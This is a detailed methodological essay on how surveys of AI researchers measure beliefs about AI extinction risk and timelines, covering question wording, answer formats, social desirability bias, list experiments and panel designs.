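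As one would expect, the 100-year limit lowered the share of respondents giving at least 10%. The drop was six points, slightly more than chance would usually produce. The effect may have been small because respondents thought most of the danger lay within a century, or because they paid little attention to the limit.

The first row isn't part of the random comparison, since everyone answered that question as well as one of the other three. Its result is also puzzling, because an extremely bad outcome could include disasters other than extinction or disempowerment, yet fewer people gave it a probability of at least 10%. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and leaving room for the other four may have led them to assign less to the extremely bad one.

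Thomas Dietterich objected to questions that assume HLMI will exist. Of the four questions, only the one about extremely bad outcomes does this, and the medians for the other three were no lower, so the assumption is unlikely to have produced the 5%. Tim van Erven objected in Scientific American that the survey specified no mechanism for extinction. The question about control does give a broad cause, though it doesn't describe how events would unfold, and it received the highest answers of the four.

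AI Impacts concludes that the median view of at least 5% is robust across question variants. That is fair for the variants it tried, but it asked for percentages in all of them and described the catastrophe the same way in the three randomly assigned versions. The results therefore can't show how researchers would have responded to a different answer format or to a question about extinction alone.

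Comparisons between separate surveys are weaker evidence about wording. In 2019, respondents to a survey by Zhang and colleagues gave a median of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes HLMI in that survey as machines collectively performing almost all economically relevant tasks, a lower bar than the ESPAI's, which required every task. Less capable machines may seem less dangerous, but the two surveys also had different respondents, so we can't tell how much of the gap between their results comes from the definition.

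### Question order and examples

Critics also suspect that the ESPAI prompts people to think about catastrophe before they estimate its probability. Question order could have that effect. About half of the respondents rated everyday and extreme AI dangers, including misinformation and inequality, before they reached the question that gives extinction as an example. The software chose these people at random, so comparing their later answers with everyone else's would measure the effect of rating the dangers first. Neither the paper nor AI Impacts' FAQ reports this comparison, although the anonymised data are public.

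Grace and colleagues tested whether adding an example to a question changed the answers. They asked 1,329 people how much society should prioritise AI safety research and illustrated the term with four examples, including work on long-term existential risks. Half of the respondents also saw a fifth example, about identifying and reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' answers differed by only 0.03 of a standard deviation, and with this many respondents an effect of more than about 0.14 is unlikely. This is evidence against the suspicion that researchers wanted more safety research only if it included work on bias.

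But this was a mild test because the other four examples stayed in place. It doesn't show what would happen if the team removed "human extinction" from the label for extremely bad outcomes, or replaced that example with a severe economic collapse.

### All tasks and all occupations

The largest gap within the ESPAI is between the answers to two questions that seem almost identical. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047, but did not reach 50% for all occupations until 2116. Both questions were about when machines could feasibly do the work better and more cheaply than human workers, not when employers would adopt them.

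The order of the dates is puzzling because jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say that reaching the task milestone seems to imply having reached the job milestone, or being close to it. Yet among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance of reaching the milestone within 20 years was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations.

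Forecasts were 69 years later for "occupations" than for "tasks", but the questions differed in more than that word. Only people asked about tasks had to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption, so those asked about occupations could allow for a war or an economic collapse that slowed research. The occupations group had also just forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had then named and forecast a job they expected to be among the last. Many chose jobs in computing, mathematics and the sciences. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate is likely to give a late date for all occupations.

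Random assignment rules out a difference in the kinds of people who answered, but it can't separate the effects of changes that the team made together. A team could separate them by asking some people about all occupations straight away and others after the series of specific jobs, and giving half of each group the assumption about science. Until someone runs that experiment, the 69-year difference measures only the combined effect of the changes, and we don't know how much the word "occupation" contributed.

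Grace and colleagues have a third estimate, which is closer to the earlier date of 2047. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered during their time in it, then projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. This only weakly supports 2047, because one area of AI can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

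Readers of the literature mostly see the earlier date. Adamczewski examined 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported either forecast. In this small sample, six articles gave only the date for tasks, 2047, and one gave both dates. An author who cites only 2047 leaves out the same survey's forecast for occupations, which is more than two generations later.

### Combining the forecasts

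Adamczewski combines the two questions by giving them equal weight and taking the median of the individual forecasts, which produces a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This makes selective quotation harder. But equal weighting is a judgement, and someone who thinks the series of specific jobs distorted the later forecast would give that forecast less weight.

The method of combining individual forecasts also affects the results. Grace and colleagues average the probabilities that respondents' curves give for each year. Averaging the dates would not give a useful estimate, because they counted "never" as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was about 784,000 years, and three answers of "never" among roughly 390 people would be enough to produce a mean about that large.

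An average of probabilities has the opposite weakness, since it is barely affected by how sceptical the sceptics are. In Adamczewski's example, forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%. The geometric mean of odds would fall from 3.2% to 1.0%, but it breaks down when people answer 0% or 100%, as many did. Compared with the average, the median tends to give later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. Adamczewski prefers the median for convenience and has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

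He also found that the team's fitted curves often matched individual answers badly, because a curve with two parameters can't generally pass through three points. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Replacing them with curves that matched every answer hardly changed the combined forecast, so the poor fits matter much less than the choice of question.

In Adamczewski's combined data, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for full automation by 2048. Some of this spread reflects real disagreement, but some arises because respondents answered different questions in different formats. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion on the matter undefined or unstable.

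### Percentages and rare events

Answer format had a far larger effect in a survey of the public. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023), who also ran a forecasting tournament on risks to humanity, surveyed 912 college graduates. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the researchers gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median chance of extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues cite a difference of about this size for risks from AI.

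If AI researchers reacted even slightly in this way, the ESPAI's 5% would mean little as a number. A tenfold drop would turn it into 0.5%. AI Impacts doubts that they would, arguing that someone who believes the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to type a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant a tiny chance. If examples of rare events lowered people's estimates permanently, those who had thought most about the subject should give lower figures, but theirs were similar or somewhat higher. AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one study with this result, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable.

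The argument about whole numbers counts against rounding, but it does not rule out a vaguer kind of error. Someone with no definite figure in mind may choose 5% on a scale from 0 to 100 to mean "unlikely but possible", yet might not accept "1 in 20" as a description of the same belief. The range of answers does not rule out this error either, because a percentage scale could raise everyone's answers while leaving worried people above unworried ones. The evidence from people who had thought more about the risk is also limited, since those who find it negligible may stop thinking about it.

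AI Impacts has stronger grounds for not treating the lower figure as the true one. Someone who has just read the lightning example may take 1 in 300,000 as a hint about how large an answer the organisers expect. Also, Karger and colleagues changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so their result doesn't show which change lowered the estimates.

The graduates weren't AI researchers, and Grace and colleagues suggest that technical training may make their respondents less susceptible. Commenters on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a forum post about the tournament, make a similar argument about experts, because most already had settled views, and about superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. One replies that the error could still be large, because a drop of three or four orders of magnitude would be smaller than the public's but would still change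 the estimate drastically. The next ESPAI could test this by randomly assigning respondents to answer in percentages or as "1 in X", with and without examples of rare events.

### How 3% and 5% can both be right

In the London survey, 3% of people had existential risk as their chief worry, while the ESPAI's 5% is a median probability, so the two figures can't directly contradict each other. If everyone in a profession gave extinction a 5% chance but worried more about misinformation, the London figure would be 0% and the ESPAI figure 5%.

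The London question was about what worries researchers, and people may reasonably care more about harms that are likely or already happening than about a 5% chance of extinction. Some people would object that this chance ought to outweigh any other worry because so many lives are at stake, but the question didn't cover what researchers should worry about.

The results of the ESPAI and the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues look much more alike when one compares similar questions. In the ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. False information such as deepfakes ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents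 to choose from a list of negative impacts, disinformation was also among the top three.

The London figure also depends on how the team sorted the written answers. It assigned each of the 3,718 answers up to three of 51 codes, so the published shares add up to about 137%. Existential risk received 3.4%, or about 126 people. "Alignment and control", meaning worries about keeping AI in line with human values or under human control, received 4.0%, and "disempowerment" received 1.0%. Because these codes could overlap, the share of answers coded as existential risk, alignment and control, or both is between 4.0% (maximum overlap) and 7.4% (no overlap). Including disempowerment raises the upper limit to 8.4%.

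The wider count is closer to the ESPAI's questions, which covered disempowerment and, in one version, loss of control. But it probably includes too much. O'Donovan and colleagues' example for alignment and control is a worry about AI making important decisions without our knowing that it shares our interests, which needn't involve a catastrophe. They define disempowerment as a loss of agency or meaning through automation, which is milder than the ESPAI's version. Including two even vaguer codes, for advanced AI and for unspecified fears about safety, would raise the upper limit to 12.0%. So the coding could understate how many people worry most about losing control of AI, perhaps by half or more, but they are a small minority on any of these counts.

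O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the ESPAI for treating researchers as experts who can predict the future. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction reveals little about the diversity of opinion and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The first point has some force, because a typed number doesn't show a person's reasons or how firmly they hold the view. The second overlooks the survey's question about 11 developments, which also let people add their own. Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI, says in Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. The London question can't do that, because its 3% leaves out anyone who takes the risk seriously but worries more about something else.

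For the same reason, the 3% doesn't support everything O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from it. They interpret the range of worries as a sign that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. But in the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed. People can expect very capable machines and still worry most about how others will use them.

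AI Impacts' published criticism of the London survey concerns its sampling and response rate more than its questions. AI Impacts concedes that its own wording, which joined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", left unclear how much of the 5% refers to the literal death of everyone. It suspects that the share may be low, because some respondents wrote about other risks and AI researchers often seem more concerned about outcomes short of extinction. Since no one's probability of extinction alone can be higher than their probability of extinction or disempowerment, the 5% median is an upper limit on the median for extinction. The question therefore does not support headlines that gave 5% as the chance of AI wiping out humanity.

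## Social desirability: whether researchers report what they believe

Randomised wording experiments show that answers depend on the question, but not whether any of the answers were candid. Social desirability bias arises when people give the answer they think others will approve of. Unlike self-selection, it occurs among people who take part but shade their answers. The two errors add up:

total error = (true share among respondents − true share among everyone) + (reported share − true share among respondents)

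Errors from self-selection and misreporting can partly cancel. Suppose that 40% of all researchers hold some view, that 50% of respondents hold it, and that a tenth of the respondents who hold it hide it. The survey result would be 45%, five points too high. If everyone responded and the same fraction hid the view, the result would be 36%, four points too low. Full participation would remove the ten-point self-selection error but reduce the total error by only one point, because that error had been offsetting the misreporting.

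### Evidence from answers that researchers could check

Most of what is known about misreporting comes from topics where answers can be checked against records. In the first American National Election Study, in 1952, 74% of the sample said they had voted, while official turnout was 63%. Some of that gap may reflect poor memory or who agreed to be interviewed. Drug use gives clearer evidence. Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, reviewed research on reporting errors and found that 30% to 70% of people who had tested positive for drugs in clinical tests understated their use. They conclude that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and depends largely on the situation, including whether the person has anything embarrassing to report and how the survey works.

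The presence of an interviewer is one such feature. According to *How to Ask Sensitive Survey Questions*, a guide from the survey software company Qualtrics, Tourangeau and Yan compared seven experiments on illicit drug use and found that people typically admitted to more drug use when they filled in the questionnaire themselves.

However, a difference between methods can mislead if the methods attract different people. If 20% of web respondents and 10% of telephone respondents admit to a poor grade, the web respondents may be more honest, or more people with poor grades may have answered online. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, could separate these explanations because they randomly assigned recent university graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form, and compared the answers with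 records.

Such records can also help test whether reluctant respondents answer less truthfully. *Nonresponse error, measurement error, and mode of data collection* looks for this pattern in an alumni survey that used the same three methods, and describes the earlier evidence for it as sparse. If this pattern exists, the reminders and payments that reduce self-selection in a survey of AI researchers could also bring in more people who answer less truthfully.

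The ESPAI and the London survey both used online questionnaires, so respondents had no interviewer to impress, which is an advantage over a telephone poll. But no one can check whether researchers reported what they believe about extinction, as a university could check self-reported grades against its records.

### Which answer a researcher might prefer to give

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) sets out four conditions for this kind of error. The respondent must have an audience in mind, think that this audience could learn or guess the answer, believe that it prefers a particular answer, and expect a bad consequence for giving a different one. The audience can be an employer, a government or the respondent themselves, and the consequence can range from embarrassment to prison. Sensitivity bias is a broader term than social desirability because it also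 covers people who misreport their views mainly to stay safe, for example from dismissal, rather than to win approval.

Nearly everyone knows which answer about drug use is respectable, but the same audience could push answers about AI risk in either direction. The entries below are possibilities, rather than findings, that come from applying the theory to AI researchers.

| Audience | Reason to understate the risk | Reason to overstate it |
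|---|---|---|
| Employer | Alarm may seem disloyal to a company that sells AI | A company that advertises its caution may expect concern |
| Colleagues | Talk of extinction may look unscientific | In a safety team, a low estimate may look careless |
| Survey organisers and readers | A high number may feed headlines that the respondent dislikes | A high number may seem to be what the organisers expect |
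| The respondent | A high estimate is uncomfortable for someone who builds the technology | Concern suits a person who wants to feel responsible |

Some respondents at the Harvard event may have felt pressure to give higher estimates when they answered just after hearing the speaker. The ESPAI's vague invitation reduced self-selection, but it doesn't prevent social desirability bias because respondents eventually reach the questions about extinction.

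*The interdependence of determinants for the strength and direction of social desirability* (2007), a study of surveys on racial attitudes, argues that bias occurs only when respondents strongly want approval, lack privacy and have a clear idea of which answer is desirable. A researcher who has both sceptical and worried colleagues may not have a clear idea of which answer is desirable.

If some people hide a view and others feign it, the reported share is

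reported share = true share × (1 − *u*) + (1 − true share) × *o*

where *u* is the fraction of holders who hide the view and *o* is the fraction of non-holders who claim it. In the 2023 ESPAI, as Grace and colleagues report, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If a tenth of the people who believed this gave a lower number, the true share among respondents was 64%. If instead a tenth of the others gave a higher number than they believed, it was 53%. If both happened, the errors nearly cancelled and the true share was 60%. For the true median to be below 5%, about one in six of the researchers with lower estimates would have had to exaggerate past that threshold, with nobody shading in the other direction.

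Misreporting affects the London figure of 3% differently because the view is rare. A little exaggeration among the many who don't hold it can matter as much as widespread concealment among the few who do. If half of the people whose chief worry was existential risk had given a more conventional answer, the true share would be 6%. But if only one in a hundred of everyone else had named extinction for effect, about a third of the 3% would be false.

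### Testimony about private fears

Jacob Coxon spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In September 2026, he claimed that AI company executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

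Coxon was in a position to hear such conversations, and his account deserves weight as testimony. But it is not a measurement, because he didn't say how many executives he meant, he had no random sample of their remarks, and outsiders can't check what they said. Someone who has just resigned over a danger may also remember alarmed conversations better than dull ones. Private remarks aren't always more honest than public ones either, since an executive talking to worried staff still has an audience to satisfy.

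Others also spoke publicly that week. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Hubinger and Marks show that some Anthropic staff can voice alarm under their own names and keep their jobs. Their statements don't show how many colleagues stay silent, or whether those colleagues are more or less worried. Coxon described different climates at his two employers, saying that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake.

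His contrast between press interviews and private talk also doesn't show how people answer a confidential questionnaire, which is neither. If executives are franker when nobody will quote them, their survey answers might be close to what Coxon heard. He was also describing a small group of company leaders, while the ESPAI's respondents are mostly authors who have no press office to consider.

### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

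Pressure to conform depends on what people think their colleagues believe, which a survey can measure. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, conducted in May and June 2022 among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey asked people whether they agreed with a series of statements, then had them predict how many respondents would agree.

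Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 belonged to the target population, having written at least two papers for the main computational linguistics venues in the previous three years. These 327 were about 5% of the people who qualified. That figure isn't a response rate in the usual sense, because the organisers relied heavily on open advertising. Among respondents, 37% had heard of the survey through Twitter, and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main society.

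Respondents were asked whether it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed at least weakly. The respondents were self-selected and answered in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They judged whether a catastrophe was plausible, not how likely it was. Some commented that they would have agreed with a milder comparison than nuclear war, and others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions at all. Concern about catastrophe was compatible with optimism, since 23% of respondents both agreed with the statement and expected NLP research to do more good than harm.

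The predictions for several other statements were far from the actual answers.

| Statement | Average prediction of agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| NLP should give more priority to insights from related sciences | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
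| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 49% | 51% |

Respondents' confidence did not indicate how accurate their predictions were. Those who were completely confident had the largest average error, 20.9 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for those who were slightly confident.

Some of these gaps may exaggerate how badly researchers misjudge each other. Respondents predicted by choosing one of five bands, such as 40–60%, and Michael and colleagues used the midpoint of each band. Respondents who had no idea of the answer would spread their guesses across the bands and average about 50%, which is close to the prediction in both of the rows with the largest gaps. The predictions could also be right about the field and the sample unusual, but that can't easily explain the result on scaling. Agreement across the whole field would be 47% only if people who believed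 in scaling were less than a quarter as likely to take part as people who didn't.

Social desirability can make researchers conform to a majority that doesn't exist if they misjudge what their colleagues believe. Suppose most researchers privately worry about catastrophe, but each thinks the others would find the worry ridiculous. They might then all say they aren't worried, and the published survey would seem to confirm what each had wrongly assumed. Researchers can also conform to a majority that does exist.

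But the misjudgement doesn't prove that anyone conformed, since a respondent can be wrong about colleagues and still answer truthfully. On scaling, respondents expected 47% agreement but reported 17%, which rules out complete conformity and suggests that many did not simply echo the crowd. Partial conformity remains possible, because the true share could have been lower still. Some people might also have rejected scaling to distance themselves from a camp they disliked. Michael and colleagues suggest reading the answers as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior".

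The respondents predicted their colleagues' views on artificial general intelligence fairly well. They expected disagreement over whether it should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and they were divided, with 58% in favour. NLP researchers in 2022 therefore had no obvious majority to please on the subject closest to the ESPAI's, though a laboratory or a group of friends could still have had its own orthodoxy.

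### Measuring a view that people would rather hide

Survey designers can estimate how common a view is without learning which respondents hold it. In a list experiment, respondents say how many statements on a list apply to them, but not which ones. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this could work for AI researchers.

1. The team randomly divides 1,000 respondents into two groups of 500.
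2. The control group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed papers this year" and "I have lived in more than one country". Its members report an average of 1.8 that apply.
3. The treatment group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I think my employer's work could lead to human extinction". Its average is 2.2.
4. Random assignment makes the harmless statements equally common in both groups, apart from chance. The extra 0.4 must come from the fifth statement, so an estimated 40% of respondents hold the sensitive view.

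A respondent who says that three of the five statements apply reveals almost nothing about their view on extinction. Someone who answers "five" does reveal it, because every statement then applies, so a good list mixes common and rare items. The method also assumes that people count honestly and that including the extinction statement doesn't change how they count the other four. It can't detect views that respondents don't admit to themselves.

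Privacy costs precision. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points, so the estimate runs from 28% to 52%. A direct question to all 1,000 people would have a margin of three points. To match it, the list experiment would need nearly 17,000 respondents, not far short of the 18,459 authors whom the 2023 ESPAI could reach, and all of them would have to answer. Blair and colleagues calculate a similar penalty from real experiments, in which the list estimate varied about 14 times as much as the direct one. Giving each person two lists, with the sensitive statement on only one of them, halves the variance and would cut the margin here to about nine points.

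Randomised response also hides individual answers. In one version, each person privately flips a coin, says "yes" on heads whatever the truth, and answers honestly on tails. If 40% hold the view, about 70% will say "yes", including the 50% who got heads and the 20% who got tails and hold the view. With 1,000 people, the margin of error is about six points, half that of the simple list experiment, if people follow the instructions. However, someone who doesn't hold the view may dislike saying "yes" just because a coin landed on heads.

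Blair and colleagues also compared direct questions with list experiments in 264 cases where the original researchers had predicted a direction of bias. Direct questions gave figures four percentage points lower on average where the researchers expected people to hide something, and 12 points higher where they expected exaggeration. The gap was largest for support for authoritarian governments, which direct questions overstated by about 14 points, and close to zero for prejudice. AI researchers' opinions were not among the main topics, and results varied so much between studies that the four-point average is only a rough starting guess for a new subject. A four-point shift would still leave the ESPAI's 58% a majority.

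The ESPAI, the London survey and the NLP survey all asked their questions directly, so they provide no indirect estimates to compare with the direct answers. A list experiment the size of the 2023 ESPAI would probably not settle whether researchers report what they believe. By the method Blair and colleagues use, 2,778 respondents would be enough to reliably detect a gap of about ten percentage points between what researchers report and what they believe, but a much smaller gap could go undetected.

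Randomly assigning respondents to named or anonymous publication would give a more precise test. After respondents had started the survey, a team could tell a random half that it would publish their answers with their names, and promise the other half anonymity. With 1,389 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference would be under four percentage points. The team would have to track how many people quit on learning that they would be named, since those departures would reintroduce self-selection. The comparison would also measure only the effect of publicity. If people in the anonymous half still shaded their answers to suit themselves, or didn't trust the promise, the answers from both halves would be biased by an amount the experiment couldn't detect.

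## One-time questionnaires, repeated surveys and panels

A cross-sectional survey questions people once, so it has limits that neither candid answers nor better sampling would remove. Its results go out of date, and it can't show whether anyone has changed their mind. If two beliefs tend to go together, it also can't establish whether one causes the other. Repeating the questions helps with the first problem and returning to the same people helps with the second, but the third is harder to solve.

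### How quickly answers age

In the autumn of 2019, machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would beat the standard human scores on Atari games by 2024. Zhang and colleagues report in *Forecasting AI Progress* that in March 2020, five or six months after the researchers answered, DeepMind published a system that did so. Opinions can also change quickly. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI rounds.

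Slow publication makes the problem worse. AI Impacts published the December 2024 results about 21 months after collecting them. A reader of the announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, could easily take them for opinions from the autumn of 2026.

In the meantime, people who needed a figure used an older one. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite the October 2023 answers as the most recent large expert survey in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and human researchers checked. The report dates from early 2026, when the newer answers had existed for more than a year. Sarma and colleagues argue that even annual assessments would be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators continuously.

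### When the respondents change but their opinions do not

In repeated surveys, a change in who answers can look like a change in opinion. In a hypothetical example, 30% of one group of researchers worry about a risk in both surveys, compared with 10% of everyone else. If that group grows from 20% of respondents in the first survey to 50% in the second, the overall share who worry rises from 14% to 20%, even though opinion within each group is unchanged.

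First survey: 0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 10% = 14%

Second survey: 0.50 × 30% + 0.50 × 10% = 20%

Worry seems to have grown by almost half, though nobody changed their mind. When opinions within two groups stay fixed,

change in the total = change in one group's share × difference between the groups

which here is 0.30 times 20 points, or six points. Such a composition effect can also hide a real change. If worry then rose by six points in both groups while the first group fell back to 20% of respondents, the total would stay at 20%.

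The ESPAI is vulnerable to this problem because AI Impacts compiles a new list of authors for each round. The table shows the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance. The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues, and the last comes from Portfolio, which gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
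| May–June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio points out that the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop came from the passage of time, so the forecast date moved 19 years earlier, with nearly all of the shift after 2022. The direction of the change between 2016 and 2022 depends on how the answers are combined. Zhang and colleagues combined the 2016 answers by another method and got 2058, which would make the 2022 forecast slightly later than the 2016 one. As Adamczewski explains, turning individual answers into a single curve takes several judgements, so measuring a trend requires using the same method for every survey.

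The largest shift, from 2060 to 2047, coincided with the expansion from two publication venues to six. Grace and colleagues checked whether the new venues caused the shift. In 2023, 58% of participants had published at one of the two original conferences, and their HLMI date differed from that of the other participants by only about three months. The combined date must lie between the two groups' dates, so the expansion can explain at most that much of the 13-year shift. For all occupations, the two groups differed by about six years, which is still a small part of the 48-year fall.

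Other measured differences between respondents can't explain the shift either. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than everyone else, but a rise of 20 percentage points in their share of the sample would have moved the forecast by only about two years. Answer format doesn't explain the shift, because even the half of the 2023 sample given the format that produces later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

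The respondents may also have changed in some way that nobody measured. But to produce a 13-year shift, a group whose forecasts were 26 years earlier than everyone else's would have had to increase its share of respondents by 50 percentage points in fourteen months. So most of the shift was probably a real change in what researchers expected. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasting markets and models based on computing power have moved in the same direction. This gives the conclusion some support, though forecasters of all kinds follow the same news and may influence one another.

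The five-year move between 2023 and 2024 could more easily have come from a change in who answered. The same group would have had to grow by only about 19 points to produce the move, and the response rate had fallen from 15% to 10%, which made such a change more likely.

### Two series on risk

Answers to the ESPAI's two kinds of question about catastrophe belong in separate series. The median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2% in 2019. The median for the direct question about extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% in 2022 and 2023 and 10% in 2024, according to AI Impacts and Portfolio.

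The switch between questions could account for part of the apparent doubling in researchers' estimate of the danger, from 5% in the first series for 2016 to 10% in the second for 2024.

The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes held steady between 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Chance alone is unlikely to have produced this ten-point fall, but drop-out might have. Only 559 of the 738 respondents in 2022 answered this question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If the other 179 people in 2022 would all have given less than 10%, that year's share would have been 36%, and there would be no fall. That assumption is extreme, since some of them surely held other views, but a milder version could account for part of the fall.

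On the direct question, answers changed less between 2023 and 2024 than the rise in the median from 5% to 10% suggests. Kestin and Soares give the 2023 mean as 16.2%, and Portfolio gives the 2024 mean as 18.3%. As with the 2023 question about losing control of AI, the median jumped to 10% because the share giving at least 10% passed one half. Across all three versions of the question combined, that share was about 47% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. The difference is slightly more than chance would usually produce. But in 2023 the share varied between 41% and 51% across the three versions, so a different mix of versions in 2024 could also have moved the total by a point or two.

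Other answers changed slowly. The share of respondents who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. Here, too, the series can't show how many individuals changed their minds, because large changes in opposite directions might have cancelled out.

### Forty-nine people who answered twice

Researchers have to survey the same people again to see how individuals' answers change. Zhang and colleagues believed they were the first to do this for forecasts of AI progress. Their 2019 study combined a new cross-section with a small panel.

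The cross-sectional survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors ran mostly between 16 September and 13 October 2019. A technical error left some questions out of some questionnaires, so the team sent a corrected version in March 2020. Of the 524 people who responded, 214 skipped the forecasting questions. The team also excluded 12 whose probabilities fell over time and two who typed unintelligible answers. This left 296 people, or 11% of those invited.

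The 2019 respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Zhang and colleagues calculated a similar date, 2058, from the 2016 answers, and they interpret this as stability. But the 2019 question described an easier milestone than the 2016 one, so its date should have been earlier if opinions had stayed the same. The similar dates may therefore hide a shift towards later forecasts, or a different mix of respondents.

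For the panel, the team wrote again to all 352 people who had taken part in 2016 and kept the original definition. Of these, 84 responded, and after exclusions the team could match 49 to their earlier answers. For those 49, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076. The same people gave both dates, so a change in who answered can't explain the shift.

Chance could explain the shift, however, since it was not statistically significant. The abstract attributes this to the small size of the panel, but a larger panel might also have found no change. Shorter-term forecasts moved in the opposite direction. In the cross-section, 13 of 18 milestones had earlier dates than in 2016, including a 25-year shift for writing a bestselling novel, even though the team had made these milestones harder by requiring that someone publicly achieve them rather than that they be feasible.

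A larger panel would have been an efficient way to settle the matter. People who always give late dates do so in both waves, and these lasting differences drop out when each person's first answer is subtracted from their second. If *σ*² is the variance of the answers in each wave, *n* the number of people and *r* the correlation between a person's two answers, then

variance of the average change in a panel = 2*σ*²(1 − *r*)/*n*

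If a survey draws a new sample of *n* people each time, the variance of the estimated change is 2*σ*²/*n*, without the factor 1 − *r* that applies to a panel. If *r* is 0.75, a panel of 250 people measures an average change as precisely as two separate samples of 1,000 people each.

### A panel of experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute started a much larger panel in June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to survey every month for three years. The institute sought out prominent people in their fields, such as highly cited scientists and influential policy specialists, so this is a purposive sample. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public also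 took part.

More than half of the panel's experts were economists or policy specialists. The industry group included only 20 people from five leading companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. The panel's average answer doesn't estimate what AI researchers think, but changes in that average over time can show how informed people respond to events.

In its eighth survey wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave about how much AI will have affected society by 2040 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The scale ranks technologies by importance, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

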